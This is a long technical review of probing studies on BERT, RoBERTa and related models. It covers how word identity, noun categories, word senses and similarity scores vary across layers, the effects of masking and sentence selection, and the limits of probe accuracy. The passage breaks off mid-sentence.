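In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Michael Li and Nishant Subramani trained linear probes on 25 models to identify the dictionary form of each word in a sentence, such as "walk" for "walked". In the lowest layers, the probes were right 80% to 100% of the time. Accuracy then fell, most steeply in models that read text in both directions, as BERT does. In BERT-large it fell from 89.6% at the bottom to 73.7% halfway up and 53.1% at the top. In DeBERTa-v3-large, a later relative of BERT, it fell from 91.4% to 30.9%, but in the much larger Llama 3 8B it fell only from 86.4% to 74.9%. Accuracy on grammatical form, such as plural or past tense, didn't fall in the same way. In BERT-large it was 93.8% at the bottom and 94.9% at the top.

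Li and Subramani also gave every word form a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. They describe the difference between the two accuracies, called selectivity, as close to zero, although it is between 0.08 and 0.15 for BERT-large in their tables. I'd expect a small difference, because a probe can only learn an arbitrary label for "banana" by recognising "banana", which is nearly enough to predict the dictionary form too. Accuracy on the random labels is therefore a second measure of word identity, and it falls from 0.81 at the bottom of BERT-large to 0.42 at the top.

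Word identity probably lasts as long as it does because the residual connection passes a word's vector upwards and adds to it. When Li and Subramani trained probes on the output of the attention heads alone, accuracy in the middle layers was only about 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.6 to 0.9 for the full vectors.

Word identity does little to help a category classifier label nouns it wasn't trained on. Information that identifies a vector as "banana" doesn't help to classify "papaya". Identity may even hurt, because a classifier trained on 18 nouns can separate them by features peculiar to each word. Category scores may rise in the lower half of BERT partly because these features fade, though nobody seems to have tested this.

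In newer models, the decline isn't smooth. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes on Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two text-embedding models to recover the exact word-piece at each position. Accuracy was highest in the earliest layers, fell to its lowest around the middle, partly recovered, and dropped again near the end. *Model Internal Sleuthing* reports the same pattern for Gemma 2 2B, where accuracy is 0.944 at the bottom, 0.694 halfway up, 0.792 at three quarters of the depth and 0.728 at the top. In BERT-base and BERT-large, accuracy falls from each of these depths to the next. These results show no sign of the return to the original word that Fayyaz and colleagues suspected in BERT's last layers, though measurements at these depths could miss a recovery between them.

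Rizwan and colleagues also found a dip on several tests of sentence meaning, at about 40% to 60% of model depth. BERT-large's dip on the category benchmarks, at layers 12 to 14 of 24, is in the same range. The overlap may be a coincidence, since the models and tests are different and RoBERTa-large hardly dips.

### Vectors spread apart and crowd together

Word-similarity tests usually compare vectors by their cosine, and two changes in BERT's upper layers affect it. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured both changes in the 12-layer BERT.

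A word's mention vectors spread apart with depth. Ethayarajh took words that occur in at least five different contexts, such as "dog" in a sentence about running and in one about bacon, and averaged the cosine similarity between pairs of mentions. When corrected for how similar random words are in the same layer, this average falls towards the top of the network. Words such as "the" and "of" have among the lowest averages although they have few senses, so the average seems to depend more on the variety of a word's contexts than on the number of its meanings.

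The vectors of different words also point in similar directions. If they were spread evenly in all directions, two random words would have a cosine of about zero on average. In BERT, the average is above zero in every layer and generally increases with depth, although it is higher in layer 11 than in layer 12. Ethayarajh describes the vectors as occupying a narrow cone.

A small example shows how crowding can mislead. Suppose vectors had only two numbers, with "banana" at (10, 1) and "table" at (10, −1). Their cosine is

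(10 × 10 + 1 × (−1)) / (√101 × √101) = 99/101 ≈ 0.98

which makes them look almost identical. Yet a linear classifier with weights (0, 1) and b = 0 gives "banana" a score of 1 and "table" a score of −1, so it separates them perfectly.

Crowding alone wouldn't ruin a word-similarity test, because the test only checks whether the cosines rank the word pairs in the same order as people do. If the first number were 10 for every word, all the cosines would be close to 1, but the second number would still determine their order. The ranking goes wrong when the first number varies from word to word. If "apple" is at (3, 1), the cosine between "banana" and "apple" is 0.975, while the cosine between "banana" and "table" is 0.980. "Banana" is then ranked as more similar to "table" than to "apple", although the classifier still separates the fruits from the furniture.

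### A few dimensions dominate the cosine

BERT's vectors do contain numbers like the first one in the example. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the cosine into the contributions of the separate dimensions, the positions in the vector:

cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

They then averaged each dimension's contribution to the cosine over 500,000 random pairs of words from Wikipedia. At layer 11 of the 12-layer BERT, the average cosine was 0.506, and one of the 768 dimensions accounted for 88% of it. At layer 12 of the 12-layer RoBERTa, the average was 0.745, and two dimensions accounted for 93%.

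The dominant dimensions also largely determine which pairs count as similar. When Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the dominant dimension at BERT's layer 11 and recalculated the cosines, the new values accounted for only 5% of the variance in the old ones. The same deletion barely changed the cosines for BERT's input embeddings. RoBERTa depended on more than one dimension, and after three were deleted from its last layer, the new cosines accounted for 30% of the variance in the old ones.

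The dominant dimensions often respond to features that have little to do with a word's meaning. Many react strongly to full stops or to the first token in a text. In layers 2 to 11 of RoBERTa, pairs of tokens in first position have an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.56 for tokens elsewhere.

Standardising the vectors removes most of the problem. For each dimension, one subtracts the mean over a large sample of words and divides by the standard deviation. If "chair" joins the example at (3, −1), standardising the four words gives

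- banana (1, 1)
- apple (−1, 1)
- table (1, −1)
- chair (−1, −1)

"Banana" now has a cosine of 0 with both "apple" and "table". With two dimensions, the result is only a tie, but in BERT-base the misleading number would be just one of 768 equally weighted numbers.

Timkey and van Schijndel tested this on 4,577 word pairs from four lists of human similarity ratings, with each word's vector averaged over 200 to 500 sentences. Standardising brought the cosines closer to the ratings in every layer they tested except the early layers of BERT. The later layers then matched the human ratings at least as well as the middle layers did. Much of the fall in similarity scores towards the top layers therefore seems to come from the measure rather than from lost information about meaning. Vulić and colleagues used ordinary cosines, so the same problem probably contributes to the steep decline in their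 similarity scores.

Linear classifiers are less vulnerable because they can give a misleading dimension a weight of zero, and the constant b absorbs any value that all words share. They can still be misled because a support vector machine penalizes large weights, and a dimension with a wide range needs only a small weight to have a large effect. With few training nouns, the classifier may rely on such a dimension because it separates those nouns by chance.

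### When a trained classifier reads the vectors

If cosine causes the fall, scores shouldn't fall when a trained classifier uses the same vectors. The relation-prediction test of Vulić and colleagues can check this because it uses a neural network to label word pairs. With 100 sentences per word, the English F1 was 0.692 for the average of layers 0 to 2, 0.709 for layers 0 to 4 and 0.718 for layers 0 to 6. Adding more layers kept it between 0.715 and 0.721, differences that are within the variation between training runs. This appears to count against the cosine explanation, since the higher layers add nothing even with a trained classifier.

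But the scores level off, whereas single-layer similarity scores drop by about a quarter between layers 1 and 12. When BERT saw each word without a sentence, the network did almost as well with layer 12 alone as with layers 0 to 2. A trained classifier thus seems to prevent the drop, as the explanation predicts.

However, it doesn't produce a rise like the one on the category benchmarks, so the cosine can't explain the whole difference between those benchmarks and the similarity tests. Cumulative averages may hide part of a rise. Recognising "hot" and "cold" as opposites is also a different task from sorting single nouns into animals and furniture, because it requires comparing two words and may need different information.

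The choice of test affects the results even without a trained classifier. Ethayarajh took the first principal component of each word's mention vectors and ran it through nine standard tests. Seven measure similarity or analogy, while the other two, BLESS and AP, check whether clusters of word vectors match human categories.

| Test | Type | Layer 1 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLex | Similarity | 0.315 | 0.233 |
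| MEN | Similarity | 0.200 | 0.082 |
| WordSim | Similarity | 0.394 | 0.325 |
| Google | Analogy | 0.236 | 0.184 |
| BLESS | Categories | 0.365 | 0.360 |
| AP | Categories | 0.321 | 0.294 |

All the scores fall in the higher layers, but the category scores fall proportionally much less. On BLESS, layer 11 scores 0.370, slightly higher than layer 1. A similarity rating depends on everything two words have in common, and the cosine has to match how similar they are. Clustering only requires words of the same kind to be closer to one another than to other words, which can remain true when finer differences are distorted.

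### Clusters that match word lists at the bottom

Another clustering study, *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (Dalvi, Khan and colleagues, 2022), seems to place categories in the lower layers after all. It grouped about 210,000 mention vectors from news articles into 1,000 clusters at each layer of the 12-layer BERT, without using labels. It then compared the clusters with existing classifications and counted a match if at least 90% of the mentions in a cluster had the same label.

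In BERT, word clusters matched the categories in two word lists best at the input embeddings and in the lower layers. The lists were WordNet, with categories such as food and person, and LIWC, a psychological dictionary that groups words under headings such as work and social life. Some low-layer clusters grouped words for family relations, for instance, or for directions in space. Matches with both lists dropped steadily after the middle layers, and at layer 12 only 39 of the 1,000 clusters matched a WordNet category and 15 a LIWC one. Clusters matched parts of speech mostly in the middle and higher layers, with 297 doing so at layer 12. The overall trend was similar in RoBERTa.

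Food and person are also among the supersenses in Li and colleagues' WordNet benchmark, on which BERT-large's scores rise until layer 9. Clustering and classification can give different results like this because clustering depends on the largest differences between vectors, whatever they represent. Grouping the four words of the earlier example into two clusters by distance would put "banana" with "table" and "apple" with "chair". A classifier that learns from labels can ignore the first number in each vector and find the fruits. If the largest differences in BERT's higher layers concern grammar and context, the clusters can stop matching categories that a classifier still finds easily.

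The matching rule probably favours the lower layers too. Dalvi and colleagues took the WordNet and LIWC labels straight from the word lists, so a word has the same labels in every sentence. In the lower layers, mentions of the same word lie close together, and a cluster made up mostly of mentions of two or three words can easily reach the 90% threshold for some label. In the higher layers, the mentions spread apart, so clusters mix more words and the threshold is harder to reach. Some of the apparent category knowledge in the lower layers could therefore be word identity. For parts of speech, Dalvi and colleagues instead trained a BERT-based classifier to label each word in its sentence, which may favour the layers that such a classifier relies on.

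The top layer also has groups based on meaning. Annotators examined 279 clusters at layer 12 and judged 243 meaningful. Of the 174 different labels they assigned, 152 concerned meaning. BERT separated land animals from sea animals, places in Germany from other places, and decimal numbers into percentages and sums of money. Many of these groups are narrower than a WordNet category or consist of names, which WordNet covers poorly. Counting matches with WordNet therefore understates how much of the clustering follows meaning.

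### Word senses peak late in BERT and RoBERTa

Teglia and colleagues tested whether a word's sense could be identified from its mention vector, for example whether "wing" meant part of a bird or part of a building. They used texts in which people had marked the sense of each word, and dropped words with only one sense and senses with fewer than five examples. For each remaining sense, they averaged the mention vectors of the training examples. They then assigned each test mention to the sense of that word whose average vector had the highest cosine with the mention's vector. The table gives the F1, in per cent, for selected layers on SemCor, a collection of texts labelled with WordNet senses.

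| Layer | BERT (uncased) | RoBERTa | DeBERTa-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.7 | 49.1 | 49.0 |
| 4 | 63.0 | 66.8 | 68.6 |
| 7 | 68.0 | 68.8 | 71.1 |
| 10 | 69.2 | 69.7 | 69.6 |
| 11 | 69.1 | 69.1 | 68.0 |
| 12 | 67.9 | 65.6 | 55.2 |

Teglia and colleagues emphasise that the middle layers do best, which holds for DeBERTa-v3, the strongest model in their study, but not for BERT or RoBERTa. Both peak at layer 10 on SemCor and layer 11 on examples from the Oxford Dictionary of English. ELECTRA peaks at layer 9 on SemCor and layer 5 on the dictionary examples. Teglia and colleagues link the difference to training, since BERT and RoBERTa learn to predict masked words, whereas ELECTRA and DeBERTa-v3 learn to detect words that another network has replaced.

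This test peaks late even though it uses the cosine, as the similarity tests do, perhaps because it compares a mention only with different senses of the same word. If a dominant dimension has about the same value in all the sense averages, it raises all the cosines alike and doesn't affect which is highest. Similarity tests compare pairs of different words, whose values on that dimension can differ more.

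In DeBERTa-v3's last layer, mentions of a word with different senses are almost as similar as mentions with the same sense. At layer 8, the average cosine in SemCor is 0.58 between two mentions with the same sense and 0.46 between two mentions of the same word with different senses. At layer 12, these averages are 0.82 and 0.79. The gap shrinks from 0.12 to 0.03, and F1 falls by 16 points. Layer 1 also has a gap of 0.03, and an even lower F1.

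The category of a word such as "Apple" depends on its sense. The late peak for senses therefore fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that the class of a single mention becomes easier to predict up to layer 12.

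## How masking and context change the answer

In all the layer profiles so far, the input sentence included the noun itself. The vector for "banana" therefore combines what BERT learned about the word in training with information from the rest of the sentence. Li and colleagues separated the two by masking the noun. On some benchmarks, this changed BERT's score far more than moving from one layer to another. The number and choice of sentences also affect the results and can change which layer does best.

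### What a sentence reveals about a hidden noun

To make a masked mention, researchers replace the noun with the mask symbol, run the model and take the vector at that position. BERT learned to predict hidden words in training, so its guesses for the gap give an idea of what the vector contains. Li and colleagues list BERT-large's ten best guesses for three Wikipedia sentences about bananas:

- For something that small farmers and large landholders cultivate, the guesses include "crops", "potatoes" and "vines".
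- For a pie made from "___, cream and toffee", they include "sugar", "butter" and "apples".
- For a popular fruit that people eat worldwide, they include "bananas", "citrus" and "grapes".

The first sentence shows that a banana is a crop, the second that it goes into desserts, and the third that it is a fruit. BERT predicts "bananas" only in the third. An average over hundreds of such sentences mainly reflects what bananas share with other things that fit the same gaps.

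Masking also solves the problem of split words. A single mask symbol replaces the whole noun, however many pieces it has, so there are no piece vectors to average within each sentence. Without masking, the nearest neighbours of "saint" in BERT's last layer include "stob" and "strontianite", which share the piece "st" with it. With masking, they include "pope", "prince" and "martyr".

### Large gains on two benchmarks

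The table gives the MAP for the last layer, with the noun visible and with it masked.

| Vectors | X-McRae | CSLB | Morrow | WordNet | BabelNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, visible | 70.8 | 60.8 | 73.0 | 45.6 | 38.7 |
| BERT, masked | 72.5 | 59.3 | 77.5 | 66.5 | 57.4 |
| RoBERTa, visible | 65.2 | 57.2 | 75.2 | 53.0 | 41.2 |
| RoBERTa, masked | 72.1 | 54.6 | 72.4 | 62.3 | 53.2 |

BERT gains 20.9 points on WordNet and 18.7 on BabelNet. When the noun is visible, layers 6 to 24 differ by at most 4.6 points on WordNet and 3.6 on BabelNet, and the best layer on WordNet scores only 13.4 points higher than layer 1. On these two benchmarks, hiding the noun affects BERT's score more than the choice of layer does.

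Masking doesn't consistently help on the other benchmarks. BERT's scores on the two property benchmarks change by less than two points, which could be chance, and its 4.5-point gain on Morrow is smaller than the spread among its visible layers there. RoBERTa gains 6.9 points on X-McRae but loses almost three on both CSLB and Morrow. Compared with the best visible layer instead of the last one, RoBERTa's masked vectors score 5.9 points lower on CSLB and 7.1 lower on Morrow.

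Masking also changes which model is ahead on WordNet. RoBERTa leads by 7.4 points when the nouns are visible, but BERT leads by 4.2 when they are masked. On X-McRae, masking shrinks BERT's lead from 5.6 points to 0.4. The two models therefore seem to differ more in how they represent the noun itself than in what they extract from the sentence around it.

### How far to trust the WordNet gain

The training negatives from BERT's vocabulary may inflate the gain from seeing the noun, because a classifier can use word splitting as a cue when the noun is visible but not when it is masked. This would explain why the gains are largest on the two benchmarks with the most rare words, and why RoBERTa, for which splitting is a weaker cue, gains less on both.

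Another result in the same study is hard to reconcile with such a large gain. As a baseline, Li and colleagues discarded the masked vectors farthest from each noun's average, tuning the share discarded between 10% and 90%. BERT's MAP fell from 66.5 to 50.9 on WordNet and from 57.4 to 42.3 on BabelNet. Yet the tuning could have chosen 10%, which should barely change the average. The baseline's MAP and F1 scores on WordNet are also identical for BERT and RoBERTa, which suggests a copying error in at least one of the tables.

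Some of the same researchers found no such gain in another study, *Deriving Word Vectors from Contextualized Language Models using Topic-Aware Mention Selection* (Wang, Bouraoui and colleagues, 2021). They used the same Wikipedia dump and up to 500 random sentences per noun. They trained a single-layer network for each class and do not mention sampling negatives from BERT's vocabulary. For BERT-large's last layer, masking lowered F1 from 54.3 to 52.0 on the McRae properties, from 46.2 to 43.0 on CSLB and from 39.6 to 38.7 on BabelNet. Skip-gram beat the masked vectors on WordNet but scored far below them in the study by Li and colleagues.

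Masking did help on two other benchmarks of taxonomic categories that Li and Bouraoui (2023) added in *Distilling Semantic Concept Embeddings from Contrastively Fine-Tuned Language Models*. The first has 5,321 words in 56 narrow categories, such as weapons and units of time, and the second has 402 words in 21 categories. The negatives for each category come from the benchmark's other categories rather than from BERT's vocabulary, so whether a word is split into pieces is a much weaker cue. Masking raised F1 from 67.2 to 78.6 on the first and from 62.5 to 79.3 on the second, although the vectors for visible words came from the best layer and those for masked words from the last.

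It is unclear which model produced these scores. Li and Bouraoui attribute them to BERT-large, but 13 of the 15 corresponding scores on the five older benchmarks are identical to the F1 scores of RoBERTa-large in the 2021 study. Because of this overlap, their paper doesn't independently confirm the WordNet gain.

In the other test, from the 2021 study itself, Li and colleagues used BERT's vectors to predict missing rules in formal descriptions of a subject. Given the rules that beer and gin are alcoholic beverages, for instance, the software should predict the same for wine. Masking raised F1 for four of five rule sets (from 12.5 to 20.0 for economics, for example) and lowered it slightly for transport.

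Masking therefore probably makes taxonomic categories easier to read, but the 21-point difference likely overstates the benefit on WordNet. Repeating the visible and masked tests with training negatives drawn from the benchmark's own nouns would show by how much.

### Why rarely stated properties don't benefit

CSLB includes many properties that people seldom write down. A masked vector contains only what the sentence states or implies, whereas the vector for a visible noun also contains what BERT learned about the word elsewhere. If one sentence in 500 reveals that an animal has fur, that information has a weight of 1/500 in the average.

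Li and Bouraoui tried to get around this by training a small network that processes each masked vector separately and keeps the strongest response to each pattern it has learned, so one informative sentence can be enough. With vectors from a BERT model that they had further trained to recognise shared properties, the network reached an F1 of 71.8 on CSLB, compared with 59.4 for averaging. The properties that improved most included "grows on plants", "is furry" and "has big eyes". With the original model's vectors, the network gained only about three points over averaging, so averaging isn't the only obstacle.

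### Filtering out idiosyncratic sentences

Some sentences about bananas reveal little that applies to anything else. Li and colleagues designed a filter to find and remove them:

1. Collect the masked mention vectors of all nouns in the benchmark.
2. For each vector, find its k nearest neighbours in the whole collection, measured by cosine similarity.
3. If all k neighbours belong to the same noun as the vector itself, discard the vector.
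4. Average the noun's remaining vectors.

The filter usually keeps a sentence that could just as well be about another noun, because some of that noun's sentences are among its neighbours. For "banana", it removed a sentence about countries that keep separate statistics for banana and plantain production. It also removed one for "lamb" about Edison's recording of "Mary Had a Little Lamb", and one for "pineapple" about a tourist attraction called the Big Pineapple.

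The filter removes a sentence only if all k of its neighbours belong to the same noun, so a larger k makes it more lenient. With k = 50, a noun with 50 sentences or fewer has none removed. Li and colleagues tuned k for each benchmark. The table uses the k values that Li and Bouraoui adopted from the earlier study, and the scores are the MAP for masked vectors.

| Benchmark | k | BERT, all | BERT, filtered | RoBERTa, all | RoBERTa, filtered |
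|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-McRae | 50 | 72.5 | 73.0 | 72.1 | 74.3 |
| CSLB | 5 | 59.3 | 64.4 | 54.6 | 62.2 |
| Morrow | 5 | 77.5 | 81.7 | 72.4 | 81.8 |
| WordNet | 50 | 66.5 | 67.8 | 62.3 | 63.9 |
| BabelNet | 50 | 57.4 | 57.9 | 53.2 | 54.6 |

Filtering improves results in all ten comparisons, especially when k is small. On CSLB, the gain from filtering is larger than the loss from masking, and on Morrow, the two models perform equally well after filtering. The filtered vectors also outperform every visible layer of the same model on all five benchmarks.

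The filter fails when the noun is visible. On X-McRae it removes 83.1% of BERT's mention vectors, compared with 39.7% when the nouns are masked, and MAP drops from 70.8 to 45.0. Visible mentions of a word lie close together whatever the sentences are about, so a mention whose neighbours all come from the same noun isn't necessarily in an unusual sentence.

Selecting sentences can also improve results for visible nouns, if the method doesn't depend on neighbours. Wang and colleagues point out that many Wikipedia sentences about bananas deal with cultivation and export, not with bananas being curved, yellow and sweet. They used a topic model, which sorts documents by the words they contain, to find up to six main topics for each noun. They took 100 sentences per topic and gave each topic equal weight. For BERT-large's last layer, F1 on CSLB rose from 46.2 to 55.5 with visible nouns and from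 43.0 to 56.4 with masked ones. On WordNet, the balanced sentences gave almost the same score with visible nouns (60.3) as with masked ones (60.6).

### Similarity scores fall

Masking makes BERT's last layer worse on the three lists of noun pairs. The table gives rank correlations with human judgements, multiplied by 100.

| Vectors | SemEval | SimLex | WordSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 66.5 | 58.7 | 70.9 |
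| Masked | 55.4 | 41.0 | 60.9 |
| Masked and filtered | 64.0 | 42.6 | 67.6 |

Li and colleagues examined the word pairs for which the filtered vectors differed most from human ratings. "Winter" and "summer", "dog" and "cat", and "absence" and "presence" have very similar vectors, but SimLex raters gave these pairs low scores. The words in each pair fit many of the same sentences, and SimLex raters were instructed to score opposites low. Raters considered "violin" similar to "instrument" and "turkey" similar to "bird", but the vectors for these pairs were not similar. A word and its hypernym can therefore have masked vectors that are far apart, even though these vectors are good at grouping words of the same kind.

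The neighbours of "austrian" show the same shift. They include "austria", "vienna" and "innsbruck" when the word is visible, and "slovak", "czech" and "dutch" when it is masked. A feature that helps a category classifier can lower a vector's score on a similarity test.

### No layer profile for masked nouns

Li and colleagues tested masked nouns only in the last layer, so their study can't show at which layer a masked noun's category becomes readable. Wang and colleagues made the same choice because they considered earlier layers less likely to be informative.

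At layer 0, every masked noun has the same input embedding, that of the mask symbol, so a classifier should score close to chance. In higher layers, any information about the noun's category must come from the other words in the sentence. Accuracy should therefore start lower than for visible nouns, but how it changes across layers and where it peaks are unknown. It might peak at the last layer, because BERT predicts the missing word from it, or at a slightly lower layer that might carry the category in a more general form.

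### More sentences favour higher layers

The number of sentences in the average also affects which layer does best. Bommasani and colleagues varied this number in four word-similarity tests with visible words. RG65 has 65 pairs of nouns, and SimVerb has 3,500 pairs of verbs. The other two tests are WordSim and SimLex, used here with all their word pairs. The table shows the best layer in each test.

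| Model | Sentences in total | RG65 | WordSim | SimLex | SimVerb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 100,000 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| BERT-large | 500,000 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| BERT-large | 1,000,000 | 2 | 6 | 15 | 10 |
| RoBERTa-large | 10,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 100,000 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1,000,000 | 8 | 6 | 18 | 9 |

The totals cover all 2,005 words in the tests, so a million sentences is about 500 per word on average, with far more for common words and far fewer for rare ones. If the sample contained no sentence for a word, Bommasani and colleagues gave the model the word alone.

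With more sentences, the best layer stays the same or moves higher. Bommasani and colleagues' explanation is that a word's vectors vary more between mentions in the higher layers, so those layers benefit most from extra sentences.

Comparing only the position of the best layer can exaggerate the shift, though. With 500,000 sentences, BERT-large scores 0.5116 on SimLex at layer 6 and 0.5114 at layer 1, so a difference that means little moves the best layer from 1 to 6. With a million sentences, the best layer moves to 15, but its score is only 0.5244.

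Li and colleagues used up to 500 sentences per noun, so their layer profiles should be close to this upper end for common nouns. The same model could show a lower peak with only ten sentences per noun.

### Words alone, in a question and in 50 sentences

Tikhomirova and Wulff compared ways of providing context in a much broader study, published in January 2026. They tested 58 psycholinguistic features, which are measurements of words or of how people respond to them, such as how often a word occurs, how concrete or pleasant it is, how strongly people associate it with taste or touch, and how quickly they recognise it. None of the features is a taxonomic category, and the sensory ratings are the closest to the commonsense properties.

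The ten models include BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and three other models of the same general type, called encoders. The other five are decoders, which read from left to right, and are much larger, with 14 to 32 billion parameters. Tikhomirova and Wulff chose 9,966 words, about half of them nouns, and made each word's vector in three ways:

- from the word alone
- from the question "What is the meaning of the word ___?", with the word filled in
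- from the average over 50 random sentences of web text

They trained a separate ridge regression, a linear probe that penalises large weights, for every combination of feature, model, layer and type of vector. Each was trained and tested on a random 4,000 words by five-fold cross-validation, so every word was in the test set once. They repeated this ten times and averaged the 50 values of R², the share of the variation that the probe predicts.

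They then shuffled the feature values among the words, trained the probes again and subtracted the shuffled R² from the real one to get the selectivity. The shuffled R² ranged from −0.58 to −0.01. An R² below zero means the probe predicts worse than always guessing the mean. Subtracting a negative number raises the score, so a layer with a real R² of 0.50 and a shuffled R² of −0.10 has a selectivity of 0.60.

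Context helped with every feature. Compared with words alone, it raised median selectivity by 0.112 and raw R² by 0.106. Averages over 50 sentences did only slightly better than the question, which requires just one run of the model per word.

Context also flattened the layer profiles. Selectivity peaked more sharply and in later layers for vectors from words alone, but with context it stayed at 80% to 90% of its maximum through much of the network. RoBERTa-large had an especially broad profile, which agrees with its long plateau on the noun benchmarks. Among the decoders, Qwen3-32B peaked sharply in the middle layers.

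The late peaks for words alone don't fit easily with the results of Bommasani and colleagues, in which more context favoured higher layers. However, Bommasani and colleagues varied the number of sentences and measured the cosine between two words, while the comparison with words alone removed context altogether and used a regression on the features of single words.

### The top layers depend on the score

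The last layer never had the highest selectivity for any feature in any model. How the other upper layers compare depends on which score is used. The table shows the share of best layers that fall in the last fifth of the network, which would be 20% if the best layers were spread evenly.

| Models | By selectivity | By raw R² |
|---|---|---|
| Encoders | 7.41% | 29.66% |
| Decoders | 0.86% | 0.52% |

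For decoders, the top layers do poorly on both raw R² and selectivity. For encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa, the top layers have more than their share of the best results by raw R² but much less by selectivity. This can only happen if the shuffled R² is often further below zero in lower layers than in the top ones, so subtracting it raises the lower layers' scores more. Selectivity alone therefore makes the top layers of BERT-like models look much worse than their actual predictions are.

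### Frequency peaks before concreteness

To compare features, Tikhomirova and Wulff calculated the average depth at which each one is readable:

centre = Σ_ℓ (ℓ/L) Δ_ℓ / Σ_ℓ Δ_ℓ

Here L is the number of layers, and Δ_ℓ is the selectivity of layer ℓ minus that of the worst layer. Word frequency has an early centre, while concreteness, pleasantness and social meaning have later ones. With vectors averaged over 50 sentences, the correlation between any two models' feature orders was above 0.30, and it reached more than 0.70 between models of the same type. This result held without frequency and the variety of a word's contexts, the two groups of features that come from text statistics instead of people's responses.

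The order of the features is less informative about how far apart they are. A profile that is low at the bottom layer and equally high at every other layer has a centre of about 0.5, so in a model with broad profiles, features can differ in rank even when they are readable at nearly the same layers. Many of the features also overlap, because common words tend to be familiar, learned early and quickly recognised.

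The early centre for frequency resembles the decline of word identity with depth. The later centre for concreteness is compatible with BERT's results on X-McRae, where the input embeddings already do well but the highest score comes in the upper half of the network.

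## What a classifier's accuracy cannot show

BERT-large sorts the nouns of the Morrow benchmark into everyday categories most accurately at layer 9. It's tempting to conclude that the model stores its knowledge of categories there. That conclusion makes several assumptions:

- The probe finds the category in the vectors and hasn't simply memorised which words belong to it.
- A higher score means that a layer holds more information about the category.
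- Sorting new nouns into familiar classes amounts to knowing the categories.
- The probe responds to the labelled property, not to something that usually goes with it.
- BERT itself uses what the probe finds.
- The layer with the best score is where the information is located.

Some of these hold up better than others.

### Memorised words and control tasks

A probe that has seen "banana" labelled as a fruit can label it correctly in a new sentence just by recognising the word. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a control task to measure how much a probe can gain this way. The task gives each word one fixed random label, which a probe can learn only by memorising the word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. Li and Subramani later used the control task on BERT.

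Suppose 90 of the 100 noun mentions in a test are of nouns that also occur in the training data. For the control task, a coin toss decides whether each noun counts as a "fruit". A probe that recognises every training noun gets those 90 right and gets about half of the other ten right by chance, for an accuracy of 95%. If it scores 97% on the real labels, its selectivity is only 2 points, and the 97% is very weak evidence that the vectors group fruits together. Another probe might score 96% on the real labels and 60% on the random ones. Its selectivity is 36 points, so its 96% is much better evidence.

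Hewitt and Liang tested probes for parts of speech on ELMo, an older network with two layers that take context into account. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on random labels. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so the hidden layer helped mainly with memorising. Shrinking that layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity, the gap between the two scores, from 4.5 to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on the real labels by only 0.1 points.

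Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. With the linear probe, ELMo's first layer was more accurate than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead in accuracy comes from word identity, which is easier to detect there. Li and Subramani found that word identity also fades with depth in BERT. So if the training and test data contain the same words, BERT's lower layers have an advantage that may have nothing to do with categories.

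Li and colleagues report no control task, but they test each probe on nouns that weren't among its training examples of the class. This is a strong safeguard. If a share s of the test mentions are of words from the training data, and guessing is right with probability c, the highest expected accuracy on the control task is

s + (1 − s)c

With s = 0.9 and c = 0.5, this gives the 95% in the example. If all the test words are new, s is 0 and the result is chance accuracy, whichever layer the vectors come from. Subtracting the result from each layer's score would lower all the scores by the same amount, so the differences between layers would stay the same.

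The safeguard is incomplete. Li and colleagues don't mention removing the test nouns from the vocabulary that supplied the training negatives. "Papaya" could therefore be a negative example in training and a fruit in the test, which would penalise layers where words are easy to recognise. This should be rare in a CSLB class with 12 training negatives, but it is more likely in an average WordNet class, which has nearly 900. A test noun can also share a word-piece with a training noun or mean almost the same thing.

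### How much effort a probe needs

Accuracy measures how well a probe does after training, but not how hard the labels were to learn. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed measuring both by the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors.

One way to calculate it is to send the labels in blocks. The first block goes uncompressed. Sender and receiver then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so confident correct predictions are cheap. With K classes and n₁ labels in the first block, the total is

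L = n₁ log₂ K + Σᵢ −log₂ p(yᵢ | vᵢ)

where the sum runs over the remaining labels yᵢ and their vectors vᵢ.

For example, 16 labels from two classes, sent in blocks of four, take 16 bits without compression. The table shows the probability that a probe gives to the correct labels in each block, for two imaginary layers.

| Labels | Layer A, probability | Layer A, bits | Layer B, probability | Layer B, bits |
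|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | – | 4.0 | – | 4.0 |
| 5–8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| 9–12 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| 13–16 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Total | | 5.8 | | 10.7 |

Both probes do equally well on the last block, so an accuracy test there would show no difference. Layer A has the shorter description because its probe learned faster. Voita and Titov conclude that such results are more informative and more stable than those of standard probes. Fayyaz and colleagues used this kind of score to compare the layers of BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA.

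Li and colleagues used small training sets, which have a similar effect to measuring description length, though they didn't measure it. A probe for one of the smallest CSLB classes has 18 nouns to learn from, so it can only do well on layers where the class is easy to learn. Small training sets also make memorising harder. When Hewitt and Liang trained their part-of-speech probes on fewer sentences, selectivity rose with little loss of accuracy.

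### Deeper layers can't add information about the input

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) raised a more basic objection in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. BERT computes each layer from the one below, so no layer can contain more information about the input than the input itself. If T is the label and H_ℓ stands for all the vectors of a sentence at layer ℓ, then

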